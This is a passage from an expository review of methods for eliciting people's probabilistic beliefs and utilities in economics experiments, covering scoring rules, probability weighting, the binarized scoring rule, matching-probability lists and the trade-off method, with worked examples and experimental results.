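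The size of the effect also varies between experiments. In *A truth serum for non-Bayesians*, Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues (2009) tested 93 people on known probabilities. Participants reported a probability of one half 15.3 per cent of the time, although it was the honest answer 5 per cent of the time.

Offerman and Palley think the main cause is loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. In their model, a person compares the payment with what they expected to receive and counts a shortfall λ times as heavily as an equal surplus. With λ = 2.4 and no other distortion, a person reports 0.5 whenever their belief is between about 0.29 and 0.71. For example, someone who believes the probability is 0.7 would rather report 0.5 than 0.6 or 0.7.

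Reports alone cannot distinguish loss aversion from probability weighting. For bets with two outcomes, the simple version of the loss-aversion model gives the same values as rank-dependent utility with linear u and w(p) = p/[p + λ(1 − p)], so the two theories predict the same report under every scoring rule. This matters more for explaining the reports than for correcting them.

### Confidence and updating

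Researchers often measure overconfidence by comparing people's reported probabilities with how often they are right. Suppose someone answers 80 per cent of quiz questions correctly and knows it. With the standard weights, they report 61 per cent and look badly underconfident. Someone who is right 71 per cent of the time but believes the figure is 90 per cent reports 71 per cent and looks calibrated.

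The same weights can make people look overconfident about unlikely successes. Suppose every student in a large class correctly believes they have a 10 per cent chance of finishing in the top tenth. Each reports 29 per cent, so the students appear to greatly overestimate their chances.

Probability weighting also distorts measures of how people update their beliefs. Suppose a person starts with a belief of 0.5 and receives three independent signals that all point the same way, each of them right 60 per cent of the time. Bayes' rule raises the belief to 0.60, 0.69 and then 0.77. Even if the person updates perfectly, weighting makes their reports 0.50, 0.53 and 0.58. The investigator will conclude that they ignored the first signal and underreacted to the other two.

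Eliciting beliefs about oneself poses a further problem, because people may care about the event itself. Tsakas (2021), in *Identification of misreported beliefs*, points out that almost all elicitation methods assume a payment is worth the same to the person whether or not the event occurs. If money is worth twice as much to a risk-neutral person when their candidate wins, and they believe the chance of winning is 50 per cent, they will report 67 per cent even though they maximise expected utility.

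This kind of misreporting can be large. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* concludes that at least 68 per cent of what researchers would usually interpret as overconfidence was deliberate overreporting. The experiment used matching probabilities instead of a scoring rule. It looked for the known chance of winning a prize that people considered as good as a bet on their own performance.

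Tsakas proposes a way to detect such misreporting with one extra question. The investigator offers a choice between two coin tosses. The first either gives the person a prize and sends a donation to the candidate's campaign, or does neither. The second does exactly one of the two. The donation makes victory more likely, so someone who values the prize more after a victory wants the prize and donation together. Choosing the first toss indicates that the person's earlier report was too high, and choosing the second indicates that it was too low, but neither choice shows by how much.

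### Reading the belief off the report

One remedy for risk attitudes is to leave the scoring rule alone and correct the answers. Sonnemans and Offerman (2001), in *Is the Quadratic Scoring Rule really incentive compatible?*, presented an early version, and Offerman and colleagues developed it in their 2009 article. The method has three steps:

1. The person reports probabilities for events with known chances, from 0 to 1 in steps of one twentieth. This gives a correction curve from chances to reports.
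2. The person reports a probability for the event of interest, such as rain.
3. The investigator finds the known chance that received the same report.

Someone with the standard weights reports 0.71 for rain and also 0.71 for an event with a known 90 per cent chance, so the investigator records 0.9 as the person's probability of rain. The investigator doesn't need to estimate u or w, because they distort both reports in the same way.

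The method needs many extra answers from each person, and it can't recover a belief from a report in the flat region. It also leaves a gap for any event less likely than its complement. The best report for such an event is at most one half, so the event never brings the larger payment, and the answer doesn't depend on the weight the event would have as the better outcome. Offerman and colleagues filled this gap by assuming that the corrected probabilities of an event and its complement add to 1.

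Ambiguity aversion can break that assumption. Suppose someone thinks red and black are equally likely, but values a bet on either colour as if it had a known 40 per cent chance of winning, because they dislike unknown odds. With the standard weights they report one half for each colour, so the investigator cannot detect the aversion.

Kothiyal and colleagues solve both problems by adding a constant to one of the payments. Their version of the quadratic rule pays 2 − (1 − r)² if the event happens and 1 − r² if it doesn't. The event always pays at least as much as its complement, whatever the person reports, so the weights never jump. With linear utility, the best report is w(p) over the whole range. Beliefs of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 become reports of 0.37, 0.42 and 0.47, and a correction curve can convert them back.

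For the ambiguity-averse person, this procedure gives 0.4 for red and 0.4 for black, which add up to 0.8. Kothiyal and colleagues leave open whether such a number measures belief, attitude to unknown odds, or both. If it partly measures attitude, the correction removes the weighting of known chances but does not isolate what the person believes.

Noise is a more practical worry. Around even odds, under the standard weights, a difference of 20 percentage points in belief changes the report by only about 10 points, so a slip of 5 points in the report becomes an error of about 10 points in the inferred belief. The added constant also can't fix the logarithmic rule, because that rule's payments have no lower limit. Offerman and Palley note that Kothiyal and colleagues did not test their method in an experiment.

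### Using a known utility function or population averages

Carvalho considers an investigator who already knows the person's utility function and tailors the payments to it. A rank-dependent person then reports decision weights instead of beliefs. With Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, someone whose belief is 0.8 reports 0.607 if all the payments are gains and 0.743 if they are all losses, because people weight the probabilities of losses differently. Subtracting a constant from every payment can therefore change the report, although it would not change a risk-neutral person's report.

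To recover the belief, Carvalho measures the weighting function w with scoring-rule questions about known chances, then inverts w. This requires the right theory as well as the right utility function. Under a rival theory that Carvalho considers, someone with the same belief of 0.8 would report 0.569.

Carvalho's propositions also take the ranking of the payments as given, which hides the flat region. Suppose someone with linear utility thinks three outcomes have chances of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and faces a quadratic rule that pays most for the outcome they rated most likely. If the payments are ranked in the same order as the beliefs, the decision weights are 0.47, 0.24 and 0.29. But reporting these numbers would make the third outcome pay more than the second, contradicting the ranking that produced them. The best report is 0.47, 0.26 and 0.26, which gives the last two outcomes the same probability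 even though the person thinks one is three times as likely as the other. Carvalho acknowledges that recovering the beliefs requires payments that all differ, or a rule like that of Kothiyal and colleagues.

In 2014, Steffen Andersen, John Fountain, Glenn Harrison and Elisabet Rutström estimated people's beliefs jointly with their attitudes to risk, using both scoring-rule answers and choices between lotteries with known odds. Joint estimation can use all the data at once, but the investigator has to assume formulas for utility and probability weighting. Any distortion in the lottery choices, including any that random payment may cause, also affects the estimates.

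Offerman and Palley proposed a quicker method that keeps the quadratic rule but divides every shortfall below the sure payment by a factor L. If loss aversion is the only distortion, setting L equal to λ makes honest reporting optimal. From published averages for loss aversion, utility and probability weighting, they calculated that L should be 3.7 for a typical person.

With this adjustment, another group of 46 students reported one half 10.1 per cent of the time, compared with 39.8 per cent under the ordinary rule. When the true probability was near 45 or 55 per cent, they reported one half 22.8 per cent of the time, compared with 62.2 per cent under the ordinary rule. The average error fell from 12.9 percentage points to 7.9, and the average reports were very close to the true probabilities over the whole range. Fitting L to each person separately did no better, perhaps because Offerman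 and Palley estimated each person's L from a single choice.

An adjustment that works on average can still be seriously wrong for individuals. Under the rule with L = 3.7, a risk-neutral person whose belief is 0.6 should report 0.85. Offerman and Palley measured the loss aversion of 50 students, and 7 of them chose as a risk-neutral person would. The rule is therefore better suited to estimating a group's average belief than to eliciting the belief of a single expert.

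### What money payments cannot reveal

All these remedies use information about the person, or about people in general, that the report does not contain. In 2011 Nicolas Lambert showed that changing the payment formula cannot replace this information. According to Liu and Saona's summary, his result applies to schemes that must work for broad classes of people who hold definite probabilities but differ in their attitudes to risk. If such a scheme pays fixed sums of money that depend on the event, it can in general reveal only whether the event is more likely than not.

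Under rank-dependent utility, a person's ranking of money bets on an event depends only on u, w(p) and w(1 − p). Someone with the standard weights who believes the event has probability 0.9 has w(0.9) = 0.71 and w(0.1) = 0.19. Another person with the same utility function might believe the probability is 0.6 and have a different weighting function, with w(0.6) = 0.71 and w(0.4) = 0.19. The two rank all money bets on the event identically, so no scoring rule that pays in money can distinguish them.

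The second person's belief could have been any number above one half, given a suitable weighting function. It could not have been below one half, because w is increasing and so gives the likelier side more weight. A correction curve avoids the limit by adding bets on known chances, which reveal how the person weights them. Lambert's result also allows another solution, which is to reward the person with chances of winning fixed prizes.

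Knowing a person's preferences makes the report more informative. In 2019 Christopher Chambers, P. J. Healy and Lambert characterised the best report under any proper scoring rule for a wide range of preferences, including ones that combine risk aversion with ambiguity aversion. For two standard families of risk-averse utility functions, they showed how to recover the belief from the report.

Liu and Saona instead change the rule to suit a known degree of risk aversion. They assume expected utility with u(z) = −e^(−θz), where a larger θ means more risk aversion. A rule is proper for such a person exactly when its payments have the form

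−(1/θ) ln[G(r) + g(r)(x − r)],

where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, G is a positive concave function, and g(r) is its slope. This is Savage's construction applied to utilities instead of money. For example, if θ = ln 2 and S is the ordinary quadratic score, paying −log₂(1 − S/2) makes honesty best. The sure payment for reporting one half falls from 0.75 to 0.68, while the payments for reporting 0.75 fall from 0.94 and 0.44 to 0.91 and 0.36. But a rank-dependent person with the same utility function would still report decision weights, and would still have a flat region.

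If the investigator doesn't know θ and wants one rule that is proper for every positive value, almost nothing is left. Setting aside reports of complete certainty, Liu and Saona prove that the payments must either ignore the report or take just two values, a higher one if the outcome reported as likelier occurs and a lower one if it doesn't. The proof starts from extreme risk aversion:

1. An extremely risk-averse person looks only at the smaller of the two possible payments. All reports must therefore have the same smaller payment, or this person would always choose a report for which it is larger.
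2. If two reports bring this smaller payment in the same state, they must also pay the same in the other state, or everyone would prefer the more generous report. So there are at most two different bets, one on the event and one against it.
3. An extremely risk-averse person switches between these bets at a belief of one half. Everyone else must switch there too, which requires both bets to have the same larger payment.

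Under such a rule, reports of 0.6, 0.75 and 0.9 all bring the same bet, so people never gain by lying but often lose nothing by it. Liu and Saona thus reach much the same limit as Lambert while assuming that everyone maximises expected utility. People who weight probabilities can also answer honestly under this rule, since they too prefer to bet on the likelier side, but the investigator learns only which side they consider likelier.

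## Does paying in chances of winning solve the problem?

Lambert's limit applies to schemes that pay in money. An investigator can avoid it by fixing a single prize and letting the report determine only the chance of winning it. Someone who wants the prize will then try to maximize their total chance of getting it, regardless of the shape of their utility function or how they weight probabilities.

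Healy traces the idea from Savage's 1971 paper back to the statistician Cedric Smith in 1961, and from Smith back to Savage's own book of 1954. Hossain and Okui (2009), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, gave the scheme its current name and a general proof. Their binarized scoring rule has four steps:

1. The person reports a probability r.
2. The event happens or it doesn't, which makes the squared error (1 − r)² or r².
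3. The experimenter draws a number K, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely.
4. The person wins the prize if the squared error is below K.

The chance of winning is therefore 1 − (1 − r)² if the event happens and 1 − r² if it doesn't. These are the payments of the ordinary quadratic rule, with chances in place of money. For someone whose belief is p, the total chance of winning is

Q(r) = 1 − p + 2pr − r²,

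which is highest at r = p.

An expected-utility maximiser values the report at Q·u(prize) + (1 − Q)·u(nothing), which rises with Q whatever the shape of u. A rank-dependent person replaces Q with w(Q), and since w is increasing, the best report is the same. Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2012), in *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities with Binary Lotteries*, proved this independently of Hossain and Okui. Hossain and Okui's proof also covers the 1979 version of prospect theory, provided that losers get nothing or pay a penalty. That version weights the chances of winning and losing separately, so a consolation payment for losers could make a higher chance of winning less attractive.

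### Merging two stages or keeping them apart

The rank-dependent formula above applies w to Q, the total chance. But the person doesn't see Q. They face a two-stage gamble in which a random draw follows the event, so w(Q) is right only if they combine the stages into one overall chance, which Healy calls subjective-objective reduction.

Healy's proof that the rule needs this assumption is geometric. He plots the chance of winning if the event happens on the horizontal axis and the chance if it doesn't on the vertical axis. The indifference curves of someone who reduces are straight lines with slope −p/(1 − p). The possible reports form a curve, and the honest report is the point where one of those lines just touches it. If a person's indifference curves have a different slope at any point, the experimenter can shrink and move the curve of reports so that the honest report falls at that point,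 and the person then does better with a different report. So only people who reduce answer honestly under every rescaled version of the rule.

Paying for one randomly drawn choice relies on nearly the opposite assumption, compound independence. People who violate independence cannot both satisfy compound independence and reduce every compound lottery.

Suppose an experiment includes both choices between lotteries and binarized belief questions, and a die selects one question for payment. A rank-dependent participant who reduces all compound lotteries to single-stage ones will report beliefs honestly, because a higher chance of the prize in a belief question improves the final distribution of money whatever the other answers are. But this participant may misstate preferences, as in Holt's example. A rank-dependent participant who satisfies compound independence will state preferences honestly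 but may misreport beliefs. To get honest answers to both kinds of question, the experimenter needs participants who merge the two stages within a belief question but keep the questions separate. No axiom rules out such participants, but an experimenter who assumes that participants behave this way ought to say so.

### A rank-dependent person who does not reduce

Suppose someone believes that an event has probability 0.8, has the standard weights (γ = 0.61), and applies them at each stage. The second-stage chances a and b are worth w(a) and w(b), as fractions of the utility of the prize. For reports above one half the event brings the better chance, so a report is worth

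w(0.8)·w(1 − (1 − r)²) + [1 − w(0.8)]·w(1 − r²), where w(0.8) = 0.607.

| Report | Chance if the event happens | Chance if it doesn't | Total chance | Value to this person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0.568 |
| 0.70 | 91% | 51% | 83% | 0.608 |
| 0.80 | 96% | 36% | 84% | 0.632 |
| 0.90 | 99% | 19% | 83% | 0.654 |
| 0.93 | 99.5% | 13.5% | 82.3% | 0.656 |
| 1.00 | 100% | 0% | 80% | 0.607 |

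The best report is about 0.93. Raising the report from 0.8 to that level increases the better chance of winning by less than 4 percentage points and reduces the worse one by more than 22, which would leave anyone who weights probabilities linearly worse off. But the weighting function is steep near certainty and shallow lower down, so the change adds 0.126 to the value of the better chance and subtracts 0.134 from the value of the worse one. Because the better chance has the larger weight, the gain exceeds the loss.

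Prelec's formula with a = 0.65, which is less steep near certainty, still gives a best report of about 0.91. With the standard weights, someone who believes 0.7 should report about 0.89. At a belief of 0.6, the best report is 0.82, but it is barely better than reporting one half (0.570 against 0.568). So this model predicts reports that are too extreme, except for beliefs very near the middle.

### What people report when they see the incentives

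In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested the rule on students at the University of Pittsburgh. In each of ten rounds, the computer selected a red or a blue urn. Students saw on the screen the chance that it would select the red one, which was 20, 30, 50, 70 or 80 per cent, and then reported how likely red was, so an accurate report only had to repeat the number shown. The prize was $8, and students in every version of the experiment were told that an accurate report gives the best chance of winning it.

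The versions differed in what else the students knew. In one, the screen showed the two chances of winning for any report they considered. A second added a calculator that combined the two chances into one. A third left out all numbers about the incentives, and a fourth described in words how the draw worked. About 60 students took part in each version.

| Information about the incentives | False reports, all rounds | False reports when the true chance was not 50% | Of which towards 50% | Of which towards the nearer extreme |
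|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both chances of winning | 41.5% | 52.8% | 28.3% | 17.2% |
| Both chances and a calculator | 32.5% | 39.8% | 16.9% | 16.4% |
| A description in words | 24.5% | 27.8% | 10.8% | 13.1% |
| None | 21.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% | 10.8% |

(The last three columns are shares of all reports in those rounds. Some false reports went past 50 per cent to the wrong side.)

So telling people exactly how the scheme rewards honesty roughly doubled the rate of false reports. With full information, the average false report was off by almost 17 percentage points. Another 60 people started without numbers but saw, after each round, the chance of winning their reports had earned. Their rate of false reports rose from 21.7 per cent in the first two rounds to 34.2 per cent in the last two, so they seem to have learned to misreport as they learned the incentives.

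Danz and colleagues also removed the belief question. They showed 162 people the list of paired chances of winning, told them that the first chance in each pair would count with probability 20 or 30 per cent, and asked them to pick a pair. Most did not pick the pair with the highest overall chance of winning. When the probability was 20 per cent, half picked a pair with more equal chances than the best one, and a fifth picked a pair with less equal chances.

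The worked prediction was that someone who applies the standard weights at both stages would report 0.93 when the chance is 0.8, but the most common error was to report too close to 50 per cent. The calculator's success suggests that some errors come from failing to combine the two stages, and Danz and colleagues attribute roughly a quarter of the false reports away from 50 per cent to this failure. They attribute 38 per cent to the task itself, because that share remained when participants were given no numbers, and the other 37 per cent to some other feature of the incentives.

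One possible explanation is that people treat the displayed chances as if they were sums of money. Someone who weights the event but not the second-stage chances faces the same incentives as under the ordinary quadratic rule with linear utility, including the flat region around one half. Several students gave explanations like this. They had noticed that reporting 50 per cent gives a three in four chance of winning whichever urn it is, and they liked the safety. But measured risk aversion did not predict who misreported, so the explanation is a guess. Playing safe also makes little difference to the chance of winning, since a report 10 percentage points away from the truth lowers it by only 1 percentage point.

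### A gender gap that disappears

A bias towards the centre can change the conclusion of a study. In 2007 Muriel Niederle and Lise Vesterlund found that men choose to compete more often than equally able women, partly because men are more confident. Danz and colleagues, including Vesterlund, repeated that study online with 147 students and analysed the 142 who identified as male or female. The students added numbers against the clock, chose between a fixed rate per sum and a four-person tournament, and reported their chances of coming first, second, third and fourth under the binarized rule.

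When participants were not given numbers about the incentives, men put their chance of winning the tournament 15 percentage points higher than women with the same performance did. The gap was 4 points, and no longer statistically significant, when participants were given the numbers. The pull towards the centre affected men more because their beliefs started further from it.

The conclusion about competition changed too. In the group without numbers, women were 26 percentage points less likely than men to enter the tournament, and 15 points less likely after adjusting for confidence. In the group with numbers, the gap was 36 points before the adjustment and 38 after. A researcher with only the second group's data would conclude that confidence explains none of the difference. By Danz and colleagues' count, about 70 per cent of the studies that had used the rule gave participants such numbers.

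### Better than money, but perhaps not better than nothing

Other experiments favour the binarized rule, but most of them compare it with the quadratic rule paid in money. Hossain and Okui had 153 students in Hokkaido predict the colour of a ball from an urn whose contents they knew, and the reports were more accurate under the binarized rule. Each student faced both rules, and the analysis left out some of the largest errors. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, started each of 120 people on one of the two rules, compared the groups' answers under that first rule, and excluded nobody. When the true chance was not one half, risk-averse participants had an average error of 9 percentage points under the binarized rule and 15 under the money rule. The other participants showed no clear difference.

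Erkal and colleagues' data also give slight support to the Pittsburgh result. The true chances in those rounds were 10, 25, 75 and 90 per cent, which are on average 32.5 points from one half. Under the binarized rule, the risk-averse participants' reports were on average only 25 points from one half, and the other participants' reports were even closer.

Harrison and colleagues avoided the conflict with random payment by asking each of 138 people a single question. Participants briefly watched a spinning cage of 100 red and white balls and reported how likely a red draw was. Those paid in chances of winning $50 gave reports that were, on average, 18.7 percentage points from one half and 12.8 points from the true share of red balls. For those paid in money, the averages were 14.2 and 15.2. The more extreme reports alone would be weak evidence of honesty, because people who weight both stages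 should also move away from one half. The greater accuracy makes honesty the better explanation, although nobody knows what the participants believed about the cage.

None of this contradicts Danz and colleagues, who compared different descriptions of the binarized rule. With the quadratic rule paid in money, they also found more false reports when participants saw the incentives (39.2 per cent) than when they didn't (25.6 per cent). The binarized rule can work better than money payments for risk-averse people and still do worse than simply asking for the truth.

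There is little replication evidence. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* (Agyeah, Samad and Trujano-Ochoa, 2025) confirmed the bias towards the centre, but only by re-analysing the original data. *Replication* (Lehmann, 2025) reports a new, registered experiment that aimed for 140 participants but ended up with 8.

Healy and the economist John Kagel collected new data and could not reproduce the result. Under the binarized rule, 97 per cent of individual participants correctly reported a 60 per cent chance, and 85 per cent correctly reported a 50 per cent chance. A follow-up with about 100 online participants per version did not show the Pittsburgh pattern either. Healy suspects that the difference comes from the slider on which the Pittsburgh students marked their answers, since his own participants typed a number. But the Pittsburgh students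 used the slider both with and without information about the incentives, so imprecise clicking cannot by itself explain why the information mattered so much. Healy also suggests that a busy screen with changing odds makes people more easily distracted by payment details, which fits the results better.

Healy and Kagel also had pairs of participants agree on a joint report in a chat window, and read the chats for signs of strategic reporting. Of roughly 60 pairs under the binarized rule, about ten experimented with the payoff calculator and only two discussed reporting something other than what they believed. Healy and Kagel then tried a linear rule that rewards people for exaggerating to 0 or 100 per cent. In the preliminary results, only one participant out of more than 30 mentioned this, and the partner dismissed it. Healy writes in the slides, "I can't get people to lie!!!" This is reassuring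 about participants, but it also suggests that accurate reports under a proper rule may have little to do with the rule's incentives.

*A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online* (Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, 2026) found similar results online when it compared the binarized rule with asking people for their beliefs without rewarding accuracy. The rule took more time and effort and produced larger errors. The increase in errors was no smaller for people who were better at reasoning about probability.

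Danz and colleagues conclude that investigators may be asking for too much precision. An investigator who only needs to know whether a belief exceeds 30 per cent can ask just that, and can set the reward so that a wrong answer lowers the chance of winning by much more than one percentage point.

### Asking for the matching probability

Another way to pay in chances of winning doesn't rely on reduction. The investigator looks for the person's matching probability, the known chance m of the prize that they find exactly as good as a bet on the event. Edi Karni published a mechanism for this in 2009. According to Hossain and Okui, David Grether and Charles Holt had each suggested it earlier, less formally.

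The person states a number q, and the experimenter draws a number x between 0 and 1. If x is below q, the person gets the bet on the event. Otherwise they get the prize with known chance x. This is the BDM mechanism with chances in place of prices. Healy prefers to present it as a list of 100 choices, one of which counts:

- Row 1: $8 if the event happens, or $8 with a 1 per cent chance.
- Row 2: $8 if the event happens, or $8 with a 2 per cent chance.
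- And so on, up to $8 for certain in row 100.

Someone with a matching probability of 80 per cent prefers the bet in the rows below 80 and the known chance in the rows above. If they report 93 per cent, they get the bet in row 85, where they would have preferred the 85 per cent chance. Any misstatement gives them the worse option in some rows without giving them a better option in any other row. The list is therefore incentive compatible for anyone who respects dominance among the rows, the condition that random payment relies on.

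Probability weighting cancels out of the comparison. If losing has a utility of zero, a bet the agent believes will win with probability p is worth w(p)·u(prize), and a known chance m of the same prize is worth w(m)·u(prize), so the two are equal when m = p. With the standard weights, a bet the agent believes has an 80 per cent chance of winning and a known 80 per cent chance are both worth 0.607 of the prize's utility. The list therefore elicits the belief of 0.8, while a scoring rule paid in money elicits 0.607.

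Someone who does reduce everything also answers honestly. Their total chance of winning is

q·p + (1 − q)·(1 + q)/2 = pq + ½(1 − q²),

because the known chances above q average (1 + q)/2. This is again highest at q = p. In *Explaining the BDM*, Healy notes that random choices of this general type do require expected utility from people who reduce. With only one prize at stake, that requirement disappears. So the list is honest for both sorts of rank-dependent person, while the binarized rule is honest for only one. *Belief Elicitation Using Binary-Choice Lists* reaches a more general conclusion: under broad conditions, lists of this kind need assumptions no stronger than those of scoring rules that elicit the same information.

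The presentation still matters, because a person may combine all the acceptable draws into one prize, as in Segal's account of selling prices, instead of treating each row as a separate choice. With the standard weights and a belief of one half, such a person would do best to state about 0.78. Presenting the rows separately presumably makes this way of thinking less likely.

The incentives are also weaker. A report 10 points from the truth lowers the total chance of winning by half a percentage point, half as much as under the binarized rule. The advantage is also smaller in experiments than in theory. In Healy and Kagel's data, the list did better than the binarized rule on a 50 per cent chance and slightly worse on a 60 per cent chance. Banko-Ferran and colleagues found that Karni's mechanism also made online reports less accurate than simply asking people, though by less than the binarized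 rule did. Under Karni's mechanism, people who reasoned well about probability did better.

### When an event and its complement match to less than one

The function w cancels only if the person weights the event as they would weight a known chance, and an ambiguity-averse person doesn't. The person in the earlier example, who values a bet on red, or a bet on black, like a known 40 per cent chance, honestly states 0.4 for each colour here too, so the answers add up to only 0.8. The cancellation also depends, as a scoring rule does, on the prize being worth the same whether or not the event happens, the assumption Tsakas questions.

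Healy defines a belief as the matching probability, so by that definition the elicited belief is correct. But it is the wrong number for an investigator who wants to know how likely the person thinks red is.

The binarized rule doesn't avoid the problem and also hides it. Suppose someone thinks the chance of rain could be anywhere between 0.55 and 0.85, and judges every option by its worst case. Under the binarized rule, their best report is 0.55 for rain and 0.45 for dry weather. These add up to 1, so the investigator can't distinguish them from the answers of someone with an ordinary belief of 0.55. Under the list, the same person states 0.55 for rain and 0.15 for dry weather. These add up to only 0.70, so the investigator can see that something other than belief is affecting the answers.

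Knowing that 0.2 or 0.3 is missing doesn't settle how to put it back. Suppose an event matches to 0.5 and its complement to 0.3. Adding 0.1 to each gives the event a probability of 0.6, while dividing each by 0.8 gives 0.625. In 2018 Aurélien Baillon, Peter Wakker and two co-authors showed how to measure attitudes to ambiguity without knowing the beliefs, by using three events instead of two. A simple version assumes that matching probabilities follow a straight line,

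m(E) = τ + σ·P(E),

for events that are neither impossible nor certain. Here P is the person's belief, σ measures how strongly they respond to differences in likelihood, and τ shifts every answer up or down.

Take three events of which exactly one will happen, for instance that tomorrow is cold, mild or hot. The investigator elicits a matching probability for each event and for each pair, such as "cold or mild".

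| Event | Matching probability | Pair | Matching probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 0.40 | Cold or mild | 0.61 |
| Mild | 0.26 | Cold or hot | 0.54 |
| Hot | 0.19 | Mild or hot | 0.40 |
| Sum | 0.85 | Sum | 1.55 |

The beliefs for the three single events must add up to 1, so the first sum equals 3τ + σ. Each event belongs to two of the pairs, so the second equals 3τ + 2σ. Subtracting gives σ = 0.70, and then τ = 0.05. Neither sum depends on the individual beliefs, so the investigator can find σ and τ before knowing them. Inverting the line then gives P(cold) = (0.40 − 0.05)/0.70 = 0.5, and the same calculation gives 0.3 for mild and 0.2 for hot. With only an event and its complement, the investigator would have one equation, 2τ + σ = 0.8, for two unknowns.

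The correction requires six matching probabilities instead of one, and dividing by σ magnifies small errors in them. It also assumes that the straight line describes the person, but this is a much weaker assumption than σ = 1 and τ = 0, which an investigator makes when reading a single matching probability as a belief. Paying for the answers creates a more awkward problem. The method asks about complementary events, so random payment lets ambiguity-averse people hedge, as in the experiment with the two bags. If someone hedges fully, their answers add up to 1 and the investigator finds nothing to correct.

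## How can utility be measured without assuming expected utility?

A matching probability can reveal a belief because both sides of the comparison offer the same prize, so the weighting function cancels. Measuring utility requires comparing different outcomes, and the weighting function doesn't cancel in the usual questions. The resulting error matters a great deal in medicine, where analysts use patients' answers to weigh a treatment's benefits against its risks.

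### The standard gamble

Suppose a patient has a chronic illness, and let immediate death have utility 0 and full health utility 1. In the standard gamble, the patient chooses between living with the illness for certain and a treatment that restores full health with probability p and otherwise causes immediate death. The investigator varies p until the patient finds the two options equally good. Under expected utility, the treatment has utility p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, so living with the illness also has utility p.

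Someone with the standard weights (γ = 0.61) values the treatment at w(p) instead. If they are indifferent at p = 0.9, the utility of living with the illness is w(0.9), or about 0.71. An investigator who records 0.9 greatly understates how bad the illness is for the patient. Analysts often count a year of illness as a fraction of a healthy year, with the fraction equal to the utility of living with the illness. The error would lead them to value a cure for someone with ten years to live at one healthy year instead of almost three.

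The error can reverse a recommendation. Consider an operation with an 80 per cent chance of full health and a 20 per cent chance of death. Expected utility favours it if the utility of living with the illness is below 0.8, so an analyst would advise against it at 0.9 and in favour of it at 0.71. (The patient would refuse, since w(0.8) is only 0.61, and whether a doctor should ever overrule that choice is a separate question.)

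The certainty-equivalent method, which fixes the gamble and varies the sure outcome, has the same weakness. Suppose someone with the standard weights and linear utility prices three chances of winning $100, and an analyst fits a utility function of the form xᵃ under expected utility. A 10 per cent chance gives a = 1.37, an even chance gives 0.80, and a 90 per cent chance gives 0.31. Depending on the probability, the analyst would find anything from a taste for risk to strong risk aversion, even though the person's utility is linear. McCord and de Neufville (1986), in *Lottery Equivalents*, criticized conventional methods for producing utility functions that depend on the probabilities used.

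One proposal is to compare lotteries with other lotteries instead of with sure outcomes. In a medical version, one lottery gives a 35 per cent chance of living with the illness and otherwise death. The other gives a chance r of full health and otherwise death, and the investigator looks for the r that makes the two equally good. Under expected utility, the utility of living with the illness is r/0.35. This method avoids sure outcomes, but probability weighting still affects the answer. With the standard weights, a patient whose true utility is 0.71 would state r = 0.176, which gives a utility of 0.50. The error is about as large as the standard gamble's and in the opposite direction.

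*Equal Tails* (2015) suggests giving all the options the same range of outcomes. For example, an investigator could add a 10 per cent chance of full health and a 10 per cent chance of death to both sides of the standard gamble, and let the original choice determine the other 80 per cent. The same patient would then be indifferent at p = 0.80. That halves the error, because w is closer to a straight line in the middle than near the ends.

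### The trade-off method

Wakker and Deneffe (1996), in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*, found a way to remove w from the answer altogether. Their trade-off method produces a sequence of outcomes that are equally spaced in utility. Here it is with coin tosses and a person who has square-root utility and the standard weights:

1. The investigator chooses a starting sum, $100, and two smaller reference sums, $36 and $16.
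2. One toss pays $100 on heads and $36 on tails. Another pays X on heads and only $16 on tails. The person states the X that makes the two equally good, which is $163.
3. The $163 replaces the $100. One toss now pays $163 or $36, the other pays X or $16, and the person states $241.
4. Two more rounds give $334 and $442.

Heads brings the better outcome in every toss, so it always has the same decision weight, s = w(½), and tails always has 1 − s. The first answer, x₁, therefore satisfies

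s·u(x₁) + (1 − s)·u(16) = s·u(100) + (1 − s)·u(36),

which rearranges to

s[u(x₁) − u(100)] = (1 − s)[u(36) − u(16)].

The second answer satisfies the same equation with u(x₂) − u(x₁) on the left. The right-hand side hasn't changed, so

u(x₂) − u(x₁) = u(x₁) − u(100),

whatever s is. The investigator can set the utility of $100 at 0 and of $442 at 1, and the sums between them then have utilities of ¼, ½ and ¾.

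An expected-utility maximiser with the same utility function would answer $144, $196, $256 and $324. These sums are closer together, but their square roots also rise in equal steps. Decision weights change the size of the steps but keep them equal. With the certainty-equivalent method, by contrast, the person with the standard weights would value an even chance of $100 or $442 at $214. The investigator would give $214 a utility of ½, but the sum that actually has that utility is $241.

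The proof requires only that s stay the same throughout, so the investigator doesn't need to know the probability of heads. An election result can replace the coin, and Wakker and Deneffe note that even the word "probably" would work, if the person gives it the same weight in every question.

In a test of the method, 54 people imagined having one of two diseases and choosing between two operations. With one disease, the common operation gave five years of life and the new one gave two. With the other, the common operation gave six years, and participants stated how many years the new one would have to give for the two operations to be equally good. Each answer became the common operation's figure in the next question, until each participant had given four answers. The analysis included 41 people, whose fourth answers averaged 31.5 years. Participants also gave certainty equivalents for 50-50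 gambles over the same range.

| Utility, if 6 years = 0 and the fourth answer = 1 | ¼ | ½ | ¾ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years, by the trade-off method | 11.3 | 17.0 | 23.1 |
| Years, by certainty equivalents | 10.1 | 15.2 | 21.4 |
| Certainty equivalents predicted by the standard weights | 9.8 | 15.2 | 21.0 |

The calculation in the last row uses the average trade-off utilities as the correct ones, and the fit is very good. In a second experiment, with money, the same calculation predicts a bigger gap between the two methods than Wakker and Deneffe found.

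Wakker and Deneffe also used the trade-off method to reconsider the familiar result that people seem more risk averse about years of life than about money. They found this difference when they measured utility in the conventional ways, but the trade-off method gave the two utility functions much the same curvature. The extra caution about life apparently came from a stronger departure from expected utility.

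### From utilities to decision weights

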